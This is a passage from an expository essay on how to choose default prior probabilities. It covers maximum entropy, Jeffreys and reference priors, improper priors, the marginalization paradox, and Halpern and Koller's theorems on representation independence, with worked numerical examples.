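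Michael Parker and Chris Jeynes address the other puzzle in *A Maximum Entropy Resolution to the Wine/Water Paradox*. They argue for a scale-invariant distribution and support it with Benford's law, the observation that numbers in many data sets start with small digits more often than large ones. A density proportional to 1/x is scale-invariant. It spreads the logarithm of the ratio evenly, so the answer is about 0.82.

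The appeal to scale is the weak point, because changing from litres to pints multiplies both volumes by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. Ignorance of the units therefore doesn't imply anything about how the ratio is distributed. Multiplying the ratio itself by a constant would change the limits of 1/3 and 3, which are part of the puzzle.

### A clash with conditioning

In 1971 the philosophers Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony raised an objection that applies even when everyone agrees on a short list of cases and weights them equally. Their example used the energy of a physical system, but a die with three faces, marked 1, 2 and 3, is simpler.

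With no information, maximum entropy gives each face a probability of 1/3. Now enlarge the space of possibilities to include reports about the die, each stating that the expected number of spots is some number r. Given such a report, each face is more probable than the one below it by a constant factor x, so the probability of a 2 is

x / (1 + x + x²) = 1 / (1 + x + 1/x)

Because x + 1/x is at least 2, this probability is at most 1/3, and it equals 1/3 only when x = 1 and r = 2. If r is 2.5, for example, the three probabilities are 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616.

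By the rules of probability, the present probability of a 2 must equal the average of its probabilities after each possible report, weighted by how likely each report is. If none of those probabilities is above 1/3, the average can be 1/3 only if the report is certain to be r = 2. A person who began by knowing nothing about the die would therefore have to be sure of its expected value. If every r from 1 to 3 were equally likely, the average would be 0.24.

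Ordinary conditioning avoids the clash. Let the die's three long-run frequencies be unknown, with every combination equally likely, and interpret r as the long-run average number of spots. The probability of a 2 then changes as follows:

| Reported average | Maximum entropy | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1.5 or 2.5 | 0.268 | 0.250 |
| 1.8 or 2.2 | 0.323 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.500 |

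When we use conditioning, some reports raise the probability and others lower it, and these changes balance. But conditioning requires a prior over combinations of frequencies, and treating all combinations as equally likely is again a choice of base measure.

Tribus and Motroni, in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, replied that there is no inconsistency. Having no reason to favour any outcome leads to the same distribution as being told that the expected value is in the middle, so they treated the two as equivalent. Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, answered that this assumes the rule in dispute. Knowing nothing about an expected value is different from having evidence that fixes it. The main problem is that new evidence fixing the expected value can lower the probability of the middle outcome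 but never raise it, so anyone who can foresee this should already assign that outcome a lower probability.

Friedman also considered vaguer reports, since no finite amount of evidence fixes an expected value exactly. If a report places r between 2.2 and 2.6, the maximum entropy distribution is the one for 2.2, which is the closest to uniform, and the probability of a 2 is still only 0.323. If the range includes 2, the probability stays at 1/3. So the clash remains unless every possible report includes 2. Shimony (1973), in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, rejected another defence of Jaynes and extended the original criticism.

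The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld took the objection further in 1986. He considered Jaynes's example of a die whose throws average 4.5 and showed that, under Jaynes's interpretation of this constraint, no Bayesian model that ignores the order of the throws can reproduce the maximum entropy predictions. Updating by relative entropy leads to a similar conflict, so adding a base measure does not solve the problem.

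In *Entropic Inference*, Caticha (2012) answers that the objection confuses two states of knowledge. A person may know that the expected number of spots, r, is the relevant quantity without knowing its value. It is then right to average over r, and the die is less likely to show a 2. But a person who knows nothing about the die has no reason to single out the number of spots. If we relabel the faces so that 1, 2 and 3 count as 2, 3 and 1, the same averaging makes the die less likely to show a 1. Someone completely ignorant about the die should treat all three faces alike, so Caticha imposes no constraint and keeps the probabilities at 1/3.

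This explains why an ignorant person need not average over r, but it does not cover a person who expects a report. Caticha allows someone who learns an expected value to use it as a constraint, even if they had no reason beforehand to think it relevant. If a person knows that they will learn the expected number of spots tomorrow, they also know that the probability of a 2 will then be at most 1/3, so Friedman's argument applies again. In Jaynes's best-known example, the value of 4.5 came from a report on past throws. That report is an event that one can condition on, even if, as a defender could say, an expected value only describes somebody's beliefs and is not itself such an event.

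## Do the invariant priors used in statistics solve the problem?

Jaynes's method works only if someone can find the right symmetries. In 1946 Harold Jeffreys published a rule that needs no symmetries and gives matching priors whichever variable one uses. The rule derives the prior from the experiment that will supply the data.

### Jeffreys's rule

A statistical model gives the probability p(x | θ) of each possible result x for every value of an unknown parameter θ. The Fisher information measures how well the results can distinguish θ from nearby values:

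I(θ) = E[(∂ log p(x | θ) / ∂θ)²]

Here E is the average over results distributed according to θ. I(θ) is large if a small change in θ changes the probabilities of the results a lot. Jeffreys's prior is proportional to the square root of I(θ). With several parameters, the Fisher information is a matrix with an entry for each pair of parameters, and the prior is proportional to the square root of its determinant.

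To see why the choice of variable drops out, let φ = g(θ) be another label for the same possibilities. By the chain rule,

∂ log p / ∂θ = (∂ log p / ∂φ) × g′(θ)

Squaring both sides and averaging multiplies the Fisher information by g′(θ)², so

√I(θ) = √I(φ) × |g′(θ)|

Jeffreys's prior transforms correctly under a change of variables, so applying Jeffreys's rule to θ and converting the result to φ gives the same prior as applying the rule to φ directly.

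Take a coin that lands heads with probability θ. For one toss, the derivative of log p is 1/θ after heads and −1/(1 − θ) after tails, and the average of its square is

I(θ) = θ × 1/θ² + (1 − θ) × 1/(1 − θ)² = 1 / [θ(1 − θ)]

For n tosses the information is n times as large, which leaves the shape of the prior unchanged. The prior density is therefore 1 / (π√(θ(1 − θ))). It is flat in arcsin √θ, and the probability that θ is below t is (2/π) arcsin √t. For t = 0.1 this is 0.205, compared with 0.10 under Laplace's flat prior. The extra weight near 0 and 1 makes some sense, because a chance of 0.01 is much easier to distinguish from 0.05 in a hundred tosses than 0.48 is from 0.52. For Jaynes's unlabelled jar, once one sample has dissolved, the probability that the next will too is 3/4, compared with 2/3 under Laplace's prior.

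### The experiment as a hidden choice

The Fisher information averages over all the results that an experiment could produce, so the prior changes with the plan of the experiment. Suppose someone decides to toss the coin until it has landed heads r times, instead of fixing the number of tosses. The number of tosses is now the random quantity, with an average of r/θ. The Fisher information becomes r / [θ²(1 − θ)], and the prior is proportional to

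1 / (θ√(1 − θ))

This function has an infinite total near zero, so it doesn't even give a probability that θ is below 0.1.

Suppose the coin lands heads once in ten tosses, on the last toss. Under either plan, the probability of this result is proportional to θ(1 − θ)⁹, so the tosses provide the same evidence about θ. But the probability of heads on the next toss is 1.5/11, or 0.136, if the plan was to toss ten times, and 1/10.5, or 0.095, if the plan was to stop at the first head.

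Kass and Wasserman (1996) show in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* that even the order of the data can change the result. For example, a coin might be tossed nine times without a head in one batch, and in a second batch tossed until a head appears, which happens on the first toss. A statistician who takes the Jeffreys prior from the nine-toss batch and then adds the second batch gets a posterior mean of 0.136 for the probability of heads, while one who starts with the second batch gets 0.095.

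Kass and Wasserman mention the possible defence that the plan is information, since people who decide to wait for heads may expect them fairly soon. But plans often depend on time or money, which have nothing to do with the coin, and the defence does not explain why the order of processing should matter.

Kass and Wasserman call the use of a base measure in maximum entropy "rather circular", because choosing one is almost as hard as choosing a prior. Jeffreys's prior can serve as the base measure, but the result then depends on the planned experiment, as the prior itself does. For the tiles with an average side of 1 metre, suppose someone plans to measure a tile with a ruler whose errors are equally large for every tile. The Fisher information is then the same for every side, so the base measure is flat over sides, and the probability of a side below half a metre is 0.393. If the plan is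 to weigh the tile on a scale with constant errors, the base measure is flat over areas (for tiles of equal thickness) and the probability is 0.264. Maximising entropy over sides and over areas gave the same two answers. Which one we get now depends on the instrument, and someone with no measurement in mind, as in the puzzle about wine and water, gets no answer.

### More than one parameter

Jeffreys did not accept his general rule in every case. When the data follow a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ, the rule gives a prior proportional to 1/σ². The rule can also be applied to several unknown means with one common σ. For a given sample mean and pooled variance from 30 observations, it then oddly gives the same uncertainty about the corresponding unknown mean whether the observations are used to estimate one mean or ten. Jeffreys therefore treated location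 parameters separately from the rest, which gives a prior proportional to 1/σ.

The general rule can cause worse errors than a slightly wrong margin of error. Suppose a laboratory weighs each of m objects twice to find out how variable its scale is. Berger (2025), in *Counterexamples that helped to shape the objective Bayesian philosophy*, notes that under the general rule the posterior converges to half the true variance as m grows. Weighing more objects does not correct the error, because each new pair of measurements adds another unknown weight. Jeffreys's separate treatment gives the right variance.

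However, that fix makes the prior depend on the choice of variables again, this time the variables used to record the data. Kass and Wasserman give an example with the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. If measurements x follow a Cauchy distribution, so do their reciprocals 1/x. Suppose one person records x and takes a prior proportional to 1/σ, while another records 1/x and uses the same rule for the new scale. The second prior, converted back to μ and σ, is proportional to 1/[σ(μ² + σ²)] rather than 1/σ. The general rule gives 1/σ² either way, but Jeffreys rejected that rule for the normal distribution.

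### Reference priors

In 1979 the statistician José Bernardo proposed choosing the prior under which we expect to learn the most from the data. The amount learned is measured by the relative entropy of the posterior with respect to the prior, and its expected value is the mutual information between the parameter and the data. A reference prior maximises this mutual information in the limit of unlimited data.

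The limit makes a large difference. For a single toss of a coin, the prior with the highest expected gain says that the coin either always lands heads or never does, with probability 1/2 each. The toss then settles the question and yields one full bit. Jeffreys's prior yields about 0.44 bits and the flat prior 0.28. Nobody would want the first prior for an ordinary coin, and Bernardo avoided such results by letting the number of repetitions n go to infinity. For d parameters, the expected gain is then approximately

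(d/2) log(n / 2πe) + ∫ p(θ) log [√det I(θ) / p(θ)] dθ

Only the integral depends on the prior p. It is the entropy of p relative to the base measure √det I(θ), and Jeffreys's prior maximizes it. Under the usual regularity conditions, a reference prior for a single parameter is therefore a maximum entropy prior with no constraints and a base measure that comes from the experiment.

When a model has several parameters, Bernardo's method, unlike Jeffreys's, depends on which one the statistician wants to know. It holds that parameter fixed and finds a reference prior for the others. It then uses this prior to average them out of the model and finds a reference prior for the parameter of interest. For the laboratory's scale, with the variance as the parameter of interest, this gives a prior proportional to 1/σ and the right answer.

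A prior that is harmless for each quantity separately can badly distort the estimate of a combination of them. Suppose 100 unknown quantities are each measured once with a standard error of 1. Jeffreys's prior is flat over all of them, and the posterior mean of the sum of their squares is the sum of the squared measurements plus 100. If the true values are all zero, the squared measurements add up to about 100, so the estimate is about 200 instead of zero.

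But one state of information then no longer has a single prior. Ranking the parameters in a different order of importance generally produces a different prior, so two people who know the same things can disagree because they are interested in different parameters. In *Noninformative Priors and Nuisance Parameters*, Clarke and Wasserman study the conflict between being noninformative about one parameter and about all of them, and propose a compromise that penalises distance from a prior for the whole set. Berger says that objective priors should depend on the parameter of interest.

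### Entropic priors

Another family of priors combines Jeffreys's idea with entropy. John Skilling introduced these entropic priors for discrete distributions, and Carlos Rodríguez extended them to continuous ones. Caticha (2000), in *Maximum Entropy, Fluctuations and Priors*, derives one member of the family by maximising the joint entropy of the data and the parameters, with √det I(θ) as the base measure for the parameters:

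p(θ) ∝ √det I(θ) × exp S(θ)

S(θ) is the entropy of the data distribution p(x | θ), relative to a base measure m(x) for the data. The prior does not depend on how one labels θ, and it favours parameters that make the data less predictable. For one toss of a coin, with heads and tails weighted equally, the probability that θ is below 0.1 is about 0.16, which lies between the values given by the flat prior and Jeffreys's prior.

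The formula still requires m(x), and someone has to decide what counts as the data. If x is a record of 100 tosses, S(θ) is 100 times as large, and the prior concentrates around 1/2, with about 95% of its weight between 0.4 and 0.6. Caticha acknowledges that subjectivity remains in the initial probabilities and claims objectivity only for how the method processes information.

Arnold Zellner's maximal data information prior, by contrast, gives more weight to parameters that make the data more predictable. It is proportional to exp(−S(θ)), with S(θ) computed without a base measure. It also changes with the choice of variable.

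### Priors with an infinite total

Many of these priors are improper, meaning that their total is infinite. Statisticians use them anyway because Bayes' rule often, though not always, turns them into proper posteriors, whose total is finite. Ramos, Achire Quispe and colleagues (2025), in *Objective Bayesian inference for the Dhillon distribution*, derive three objective priors and find that Jeffreys's prior and the reference prior lead to proper posteriors, but Zellner's does not. Replacing an improper prior with a very broad proper one may only hide the problem, since the answer can then depend heavily on how broad the new prior is.

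An improper prior can also give a posterior that looks sensible but is badly wrong. The statistician Mervyn Stone imagined a four-sided die marked a, b, a⁻¹ and b⁻¹. Someone rolls it many times and writes down the symbols in order, cancelling any symbol that lands next to its inverse. One more roll then either lengthens the string or cancels its last symbol. The problem is to find the probability that this last roll cancelled a symbol, given only the final string.

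Four earlier strings could have led to the final one, three longer than it and one shorter. A flat prior over all strings makes the four equally probable, so it puts the probability of a cancellation at 3/4. But whatever the earlier string was, only one face in four cancels its last symbol. A person who paid 75 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if there was a cancellation would lose 50 cents on average.

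A proper prior that gives equal probability to every string up to some large maximum length shows where the calculation fails. Because the number of strings triples with each extra symbol, most strings are close to the maximum length. In about two thirds of cases, the final string is so long that the last roll must have lengthened it. The probability of a cancellation is 3/4 only in the remaining third, so the overall probability is 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, which is correct.

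### The marginalization paradox

In the early 1970s Stone, Philip Dawid and James Zidek found that two calculations that both look valid can disagree when the prior is improper. Kass and Wasserman reproduce one of their examples, and a version with only three numbers shows the problem.

Ann records three waiting times of 1, 3 and 1 minutes. She knows that the average wait halved after either the first or the second wait, and considers both equally probable. She gives a flat prior to the unknown initial rate η, which is one divided by the initial average wait. The likelihood is proportional to 4η³ exp(−9η) for the early change and 2η³ exp(−6η) for the late one. Integrating over η gives relative weights of 4/9⁴ and 2/6⁴, so the late change has a probability of 0.72.

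Ann's answer depends only on the ratios between the times, because measuring them in seconds would not alter it. Ben knows only those ratios. Their distribution does not involve η, so he needs no prior for η. His weights are 4/9³ and 2/6³, and his probability for the late change is 0.63.

No change to Ben's prior for the two change points can make his answer agree with Ann's on every set of data. A new prior would multiply his odds by a constant, but the factor that separates his odds from Ann's, which is 9/6 here, varies with the data. Dawid, Stone and Zidek proved that proper priors cannot produce this conflict. If one person's answer under a proper prior depends only on what the other person knows, the other can always match it. In this example, any proper prior for η would make Ann's answer depend on the actual times as well as their ratios, so a difference from Ben's answer would not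 be a paradox.

Jaynes took the paradox seriously enough to dispute it for years. Wallstrom (2007) reports in *The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes' Law* that Jaynes accused his opponents of reasoning intuitively about infinite quantities. An improper prior has meaning only as the limit of a sequence of proper priors, and Jaynes claimed that taking this limit carefully would show that the two people had used different prior information. Wallstrom adds that nobody seems to have carried out that analysis. In this example, Ann can remove the disagreement by using 1/η, the scale prior that Jaynes derived from symmetry, but that does not fix the ignorance priors for more complicated problems.

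Dawid, Stone and Zidek agreed that improper priors need limits, so Wallstrom looks at which kind of limit each side used. Jaynes required the posteriors to converge for each fixed set of data. Stone required them to be close on average over the data that the proper priors predict. In the die example, the posterior for any fixed string does approach the one from the flat prior, but at every stage of the limit it is still far from it for two thirds of the strings that actually occur. Using Stone's kind of limit removes the paradox.

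Such limits seem to be rare. They exist for location and scale parameters, which explains why improper priors work well in simple problems, but apparently not for the ignorance priors of many problems with several related variables. Wallstrom points out that this is also a problem for maximum entropy, whose base measure is supposed to represent complete ignorance. Podobnik and Živko (2005), in *On Consistent and Calibrated Inference about the Parameters of Sampling Distributions*, similarly guarantee consistency only for problems that reduce to finding a location. Coin tossing is not one of them, and they suggest that it may be best to avoid numerical conclusions there until there are plenty of data.

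### Models with many parameters

Jeffreys's prior can perform badly even when it is proper. In *Far from Asymptopia*, Abbott and Machta (2022) fitted models of radioactive decay to measurements at 26 times. Each model describes a mixture of elements with unknown decay rates. With three rates, Jeffreys's prior gave a reasonable fit. With 26 rates and the same data, its posterior lay more than 20 standard deviations from the best fit, and the expected information gain from the data fell below one bit.

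The extra rates hardly affect the predictions, but they do change the prior. Abbott and Machta illustrate this with a model whose possible predictions form a long, thin cone. One parameter gives the position along the cone, which can be estimated from the data, and 25 others give the position across it, where differences are too small to detect. Jeffreys's prior assigns probability in proportion to volume, so the 25 undetectable parameters make its density along the cone proportional to the 25th power of the distance from the tip. Doubling the distance multiplies the density by about 34 million.

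Their alternative is to maximise the expected gain in information for the amount of data one will actually have, without taking Bernardo's limit. The resulting prior usually puts all its weight on separate points, and extra parameters barely affect it. It approaches Jeffreys's prior as data accumulate, but the amount required can be absurdly large. If one parameter matters 10⁻¹⁰ times as much as another, detecting its effect takes about 10²⁰ repetitions. The prior also depends on how much data somebody plans to collect, so another feature of the experiment affects beliefs held before it.

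*The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood* (2017) argues that reference and maximum entropy priors fail in large models because they rely on arguments about unlimited data. But such priors don't always fail when there are many parameters. In *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression*, Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz (2023) ran a large set of simulations in which the number of parameters grew with the number of observations. A rescaled estimate based on Jeffreys's prior was accurate, even where standard estimates did not exist. They used the prior to correct an estimate, though, so its success does not show that it describes ignorance.

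A simpler failure is that Jeffreys's rule gives different answers when the possible cases are divided differently, even though relabelling a parameter doesn't change its answers. Berger considers three observations that fall into 1,000 possible cells, two of them in the same cell. Jeffreys's prior acts like half an extra observation in every cell, or 500 in all. The cell with two observations gets a probability of 2.5/503, or 0.005, and the 998 empty cells together get 0.992. If the statistician had distinguished only the two occupied cells and "anything else" from the start, "anything else" would have got 0.5/4.5, or 0.11.

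### What objective Bayesians now aim for

Jeffreys at first believed that any body of evidence justifies exactly one probability. By the 1950s he was suggesting that scientists could choose among equally good priors by international agreement, as they had chosen units of measurement. Kass and Wasserman found in 1996 that most people in the field had moved in this direction and rarely defended a prior as truly noninformative. They considered Jeffreys's rule and its variants reasonable for large samples, but warned against trusting any default when there is little data per parameter. A convention would allow people with the same information to agree on a prior, as Jaynes wanted, but their agreement would come from the convention rather than from the information.

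Recent statements of the aim are similarly modest. *Bayesimax Theory* (2025) describes objective Bayesian analysis as a search for priors that minimise subjective influence while keeping decisions coherent, and objects that maximum entropy priors ignore how informative the data will be. James Berger, José Bernardo and Dongchu Sun recommend reference priors in *Objective Bayesian Inference* (2024). But *Properly constrained reference priors decay rates for efficient and robust posterior inference* (2024) concludes that no existing method satisfies every criterion, including objectivity, ease of computation and a finite integral.

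There is still no settled way to assign prior probabilities to whole models. With 30 variables that might or might not belong in a model, there are 2³⁰ possible models. If each is given equal probability, then before any data there is a 96% chance that the right model contains between 10 and 20 variables, and about a one-in-a-billion chance that it contains none. Giving equal probability to each number of variables instead raises the chance that it contains none to 1/31. *Objective Model Prior Probabilities in Variable Selection* (2026) compares eight priors for this problem on eight desirable properties and recommends none of them for general use.

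## Could any rule for default probabilities be independent of representation?

The priors in the last two sections all depend on a choice of symmetry, experiment or parameter of interest. In *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* (1995, final version 2004), Halpern and Koller asked whether a better rule could avoid such choices. The philosopher Wesley Salmon had proposed in 1961 that a method of induction should give matching answers in every language, but the method he favoured failed this test. Halpern and Koller prove that any rule that passes it lacks much of what people want from default probabilities.

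### Inference procedures and translations

This work's definition of an inference procedure covers far more than maximum entropy. The input is a set of constraints on probabilities, such as "the probability of rain is at least 0.6", and usually many distributions satisfy them. The procedure selects one or more of these distributions, and its conclusions are the statements that hold for every distribution selected. Maximum entropy normally selects just one, while logical entailment selects every distribution that satisfies the constraints and so yields only the conclusions they guarantee.

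Entailment does not depend on the vocabulary, but it is very weak. If we know that at least 90% of birds fly, entailment gives no useful probability that a red bird flies, because red birds might be the exception. Most people would assume that colour makes no difference.

To compare two vocabularies we need a way to translate between them. An embedding f turns each event S in one vocabulary into an event f(S) in the other, and preserves "or" and "not":

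f(S or T) = f(S) or f(T), and f(not S) = not f(S)

An embedding f is faithful if S implies T exactly when f(S) implies f(T), so the translation adds no logical information. For example, it is faithful to translate *colourful* as "red, blue or green". It is not faithful to translate two unrelated propositions p and q by the same proposition r, because that would imply p and q are always true together.

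In the bird example, if we translate *flying bird* as "is a bird and flies", the impossible state of a flying bird that is not a bird has no counterpart. Halpern and Koller therefore remove that state from the list first, which makes the translation faithful.

A procedure is representation independent if every faithful embedding preserves its conclusions. We get the same result whether we translate the constraints before applying the procedure or translate the conclusions afterward.

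### Robustness

Halpern and Koller first tried a stricter requirement, which they call robustness. Suppose we add a constraint that connects one subject to others but rules out none of the distributions over that subject that were possible before. A robust procedure still gives the same conclusions about the subject. This sounds reasonable, since learning how many centimetres are in a foot should not change anyone's opinion about a distance in feet.

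But under mild assumptions about which constraints the procedure can handle, every robust procedure is essentially entailment (Theorem 3.4). That is, if the procedure places a probability strictly between α and β, the constraints alone already guarantee that the probability is at least α and at most β.

Three coins illustrate the proof. Suppose that, without any information, a procedure gives each coin a probability of heads above 0.4. We then add the constraint that at most one of the three lands heads. Each coin, taken alone, could still have any probability of heads from 0 to 1, so a robust procedure must keep all three probabilities above 0.4. Their sum is then more than 1.2, but it cannot exceed 1 if at most one coin can land heads. The general proof uses overlapping events to extend this argument to other constraints.

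Maximum entropy is not robust. It initially gives each of the three coins a probability of 1/2 of landing heads. Adding the constraint that at most one coin lands heads leaves four equally likely outcomes, so the probability for each coin falls to 1/4. This change is hard to criticise, because anyone who treats the coins alike has to lower the probability to 1/3 or less. The theorem therefore seems to be a stronger objection to requiring robustness than to using maximum entropy.

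### What representation independence rules out

Representation independence is weaker than robustness but still very restrictive. If the constraints contain only certainties, a representation-independent procedure is again essentially entailment (Theorem 4.11). If we know only that T is true, then S has probability 1 when T implies it and probability 0 when T excludes it. Otherwise, the procedure can conclude at most that the probability of S is neither 0 nor 1.

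The colour example shows why. Suppose that, without any information, a representation-independent rule gives *colourful* a probability of a. We can faithfully translate *colourful* as *red* and *colourless* as *not red*, so *red* must also have probability a. The same goes for *blue* and *green*. But "red, blue or green" is also a faithful translation of *colourful*, so it must have probability a too. If the colours exclude one another, its probability is 3a, so a must be 0. We can also swap *colourful* and *colourless*, so *colourless* must have probability 0 as well. One of the two must be true, so no single number works as the probability of *colourful*.

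A range of probabilities works only if it extends from 0 to 1. If the rule only put the probability of *colourful* above 0.1, then each of ten exclusive colours would also need a probability above 0.1, and the total would be more than 1. With enough colours, the same argument rules out any lower bound above 0. It also rules out any upper bound below 1, because an upper bound on *colourful* sets a lower bound on *colourless*. The logician Jeff Paris had already shown in 1994 that no rule that always selects a single distribution can satisfy a narrower version of the requirement.

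Theorem 4.11 covers more than cases of complete ignorance. A richer logic can express a statistic about a population, such as "90% of the birds on this island fly", as something known for certain. Halpern and Koller note that the theorem applies to such information too. A representation-independent rule therefore cannot use this statistic to give a particular bird a 90% probability of flying.

A further theorem (4.16) shows that when constraints can contain probabilities, no representation-independent rule can treat unrelated matters as independent by default. Under such a default, if our information concerns only S, and T belongs to a separate subject, the probability that both are true is the probability of S times the probability of T. Many people would like a rule to have this property, and maximum entropy does.

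To see why, suppose we know only that a coin's probability of heads, a, is between 1/3 and 2/3. It may also rain tomorrow, with some unknown probability b. Consider the event that the coin lands heads and it rains, or the coin lands tails and it stays dry. If the coin and the weather are independent, this event has probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

which is a weighted average of a and 1 − a. It is therefore between 1/3 and 2/3, whatever the value of b.

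We can also keep the coin and replace the weather with the suit of a playing card. We then translate "heads and rain, or tails and dry" as "the card is a spade". Heads with rain becomes heads with a spade, tails with dry weather becomes tails with a spade, and the other two combinations become heads or tails with another suit. This translation is faithful and does not affect what we know about the coin, so a representation-independent rule would have to give spades a probability of at least 1/3. The same argument applies to hearts, diamonds and clubs, so the four probabilities would add up to at least 4/3.

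### Rules that escape

These theorems leave some room for representation-independent rules that go beyond entailment, and Halpern and Koller constructed some deliberately odd ones. When all the constraints are certainties, one rule adds only that every undecided event has a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Otherwise, it adds nothing to entailment. Another agrees with entailment unless the information is exactly that some event has a probability of at least 1/4, in which case it raises the bound to 1/3.

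The second rule is representation independent when the number of cases is finite, because a faithful translation of such a constraint has the same form. It is also consistent. If we learn that four exclusive outcomes each have a probability of at least 1/4, the information no longer has the special form, so the rule allows only the conclusions that the information entails, including that each outcome has a probability of exactly 1/4.

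In 1995 Halpern and Koller claimed that no such rule could ignore irrelevant information, even in a minimal sense. The computer scientist Manfred Jaeger refuted this claim in 1996 with a procedure much like the 1/4 rule. Halpern and Koller acknowledge the correction in the final version of their paper and say that the result seems to need the full strength of robustness. The abstract still describes the result in much the same terms as the earlier claim, so the theorems are a more reliable guide.

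Jaeger also constructed a less artificial rule, described in *Measure Selection* (2013). It first finds the coarsest partition that can express the constraints, then maximises entropy over that partition. It leaves open how the probability of each cell is divided among its members.

For example, suppose we know only that the probability of life on Mars is at most 0.9. Maximum entropy gives 0.5 with the single proposition *life*, but 0.75 with the two propositions *plant life* and *animal life*. Jaeger's rule gives 0.5 in both vocabularies because it uses only the cases that the constraint distinguishes, which are life and no life. The rule also resolves the disagreement about birds. The constraint that half of all birds fly distinguishes flying birds, flightless birds and everything else, so the rule gives a probability of 2/3 that something is a bird in both vocabularies.

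With no constraints, the coarsest partition has a single cell, so the rule gives no probabilities, as Theorem 4.11 requires. Even a weak constraint can change the rule's answer abruptly. If we learn that the probability of life on Mars is at most 0.999999, the answer goes from anything between 0 and 1 to exactly 0.5. Jaeger defends such jumps by arguing that the constraint introduces a concept, here life on Mars, which the list of cases should then include.

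This makes the answer depend heavily on which concepts appear in the information. If we learn instead that plant life and animal life each have a probability of at most 0.999999, the partition has four cells and the probability of life is 0.75. Neither piece of information excludes much, but switching from one to the other changes the answer as much as changing the vocabulary did before.

As Theorem 4.16 requires, Jaeger's rule does not assume independence by default. If we know only that the probability of life on Mars is at most 0.9, the rule does not rule out that there is life on Mars exactly when it rains in Paris tomorrow. But if we also know that the probability of rain is at most 0.8, the rule has separate cases for life and for rain. It then gives each a probability of 0.5, and gives both together a probability of 0.25.

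### Invariance under chosen translations

One could also question whether default probabilities must stay the same under every faithful translation. Halpern and Koller give an example in which a faithful translation seems unreasonable. Suppose we know that at least one object in a room is heavy. We translate "x is heavy" as "x is heavy, and so are the objects named c₁ to c₁₀₀". This adds no logical information, because all hundred names might refer to the same object. But someone given the translated version could reasonably think it more likely that some other object in the room is heavy too.

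They doubt that a better definition would avoid the theorems, because the colour argument uses only natural translations and similar arguments worked against every definition they tried. Since a choice of vocabulary can carry information, they conclude that a rule should be invariant only under translations that the user considers reasonable. For example, a user may accept replacing *colourful* with "red, blue or green" but not *red* with *sparrow*.

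Their construction starts with a set of priors for each vocabulary. Among the distributions that satisfy the given constraints, it replaces each prior with the one that has the smallest relative entropy with respect to that prior. A conclusion follows if it holds in all the resulting distributions.

This method works because relative entropy updating respects translation. Let μ be a prior over some cases xᵢ, and let ν be a matching prior in a finer vocabulary that divides each case into smaller ones. Let νᵢ be the distribution that ν gives within case xᵢ, and let primes mark candidates for the new distribution. Then

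KL(ν′ ‖ ν) = KL(μ′ ‖ μ) + Σ μ′(xᵢ) KL(ν′ᵢ ‖ νᵢ)

where KL is the relative entropy. (The published proof omits the weights μ′(xᵢ), but this does not affect the conclusion.) Constraints stated in the coarser vocabulary restrict only μ′. The last term is zero if the proportions within each case stay the same, so people who use the two vocabularies end up minimising the same quantity. For example, suppose one person gives *colourful* a prior probability of 1/2, and another gives *red*, *blue* and *green* 1/6 each. If both learn that the probability of *colourful* is 0.7, the second person's three probabilities rise to 0.233 each, which again add up to 0.7.

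The procedure is therefore invariant under a translation exactly when the translation matches the two sets of priors (Theorem 6.9). Maximum entropy is the special case in which each set contains only the uniform prior, so it is invariant under translations that divide every case into the same number of smaller cases. Replacing *colourful* with three colours changes the answer if *colourless* remains a single case, but not if we also divide *colourless* into black, white and grey.

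A set of priors that is invariant under every faithful translation must contain every prior that gives each undecided event a probability strictly between 0 and 1, which again yields essential entailment. Requiring invariance under fewer translations allows a smaller set of priors and stronger conclusions.

Halpern and Koller work out one compromise in detail. Suppose the vocabulary has one group of words for colours and another for kinds of animal. The priors are all the distributions that make the two groups independent. Without constraints, this set does not give a probability for *colourful* or for *bird*. But if we learn that their probabilities are 0.7 and 0.2, the procedure gives 0.14 for a colourful bird.

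This answer stays the same if we replace *colourful* with "red, blue or green", because the translation does not mix the groups. Reordering the groups does not change it either. However, a translation that replaced *bird* with another colour word would put both propositions in the same group, where the procedure does not assume independence. The procedure keeps default independence between groups and a large class of invariances, but someone has to choose the groups.

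A set of priors can also learn from data. In 1996 the statistician Peter Walley proposed a set of priors for problems such as drawing marbles from a bag, and showed that its answers do not depend on how people classify the colours. Before any draws, the probability that the next marble is red can be anything from 0 to 1. After n draws, of which r were red, it lies between

r / (n + s) and (r + s) / (n + s)

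where s is a positive constant that controls how quickly the range narrows. If s = 1, then three red marbles in ten draws give a range from 0.27 to 0.36, regardless of how many other colours the vocabulary distinguishes. If we instead extend Laplace's formula by adding one imaginary marble of each colour, the probability is 0.33 with two colours and 0.20 with ten. Walley's method avoids this dependence at the cost of giving a range, and somebody still has to choose s.

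### Why Shore and Johnson found an invariant rule

A well-known theorem appears to contradict these results. In *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (1980), Shore and Johnson looked for a rule that turns a prior and new constraints into a new distribution. They required that the result be unique and not depend on the choice of coordinates. Two further axioms concern ways of dividing a problem. When we receive separate information about two independent systems, we should get the same answer whether we treat them separately or together. Likewise, when we receive separate information about non-overlapping subsets of the cases, updating within each subset should give the same answer as updating over the whole list.

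Shore and Johnson considered rules that minimise some function of the old and new distributions. They showed that only minimising relative entropy, or a function that always gives the same answers, satisfies all their axioms, so the rule is invariant under changes of coordinates and keeps independent systems independent.

There is no contradiction, because Shore and Johnson's rule takes a prior as an input. When we change coordinates, we have to convert the prior along with the constraints. The procedures in Halpern and Koller's theorems take only constraints, so any prior must come from the procedure itself.

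For example, people who describe tiles by side length and people who describe them by area will agree once they use the same base measure. But coordinate invariance does not determine which base measure they should use, and one that is uniform over side length gives different probabilities from one that is uniform over area.

Maximum entropy without a prior satisfies only a weaker form of invariance. Halpern and Koller point out that the corresponding axiom covers only some of the translations that divide every case equally. It does not cover dividing *colourful* into three while leaving *colourless* whole, because that division is unequal.

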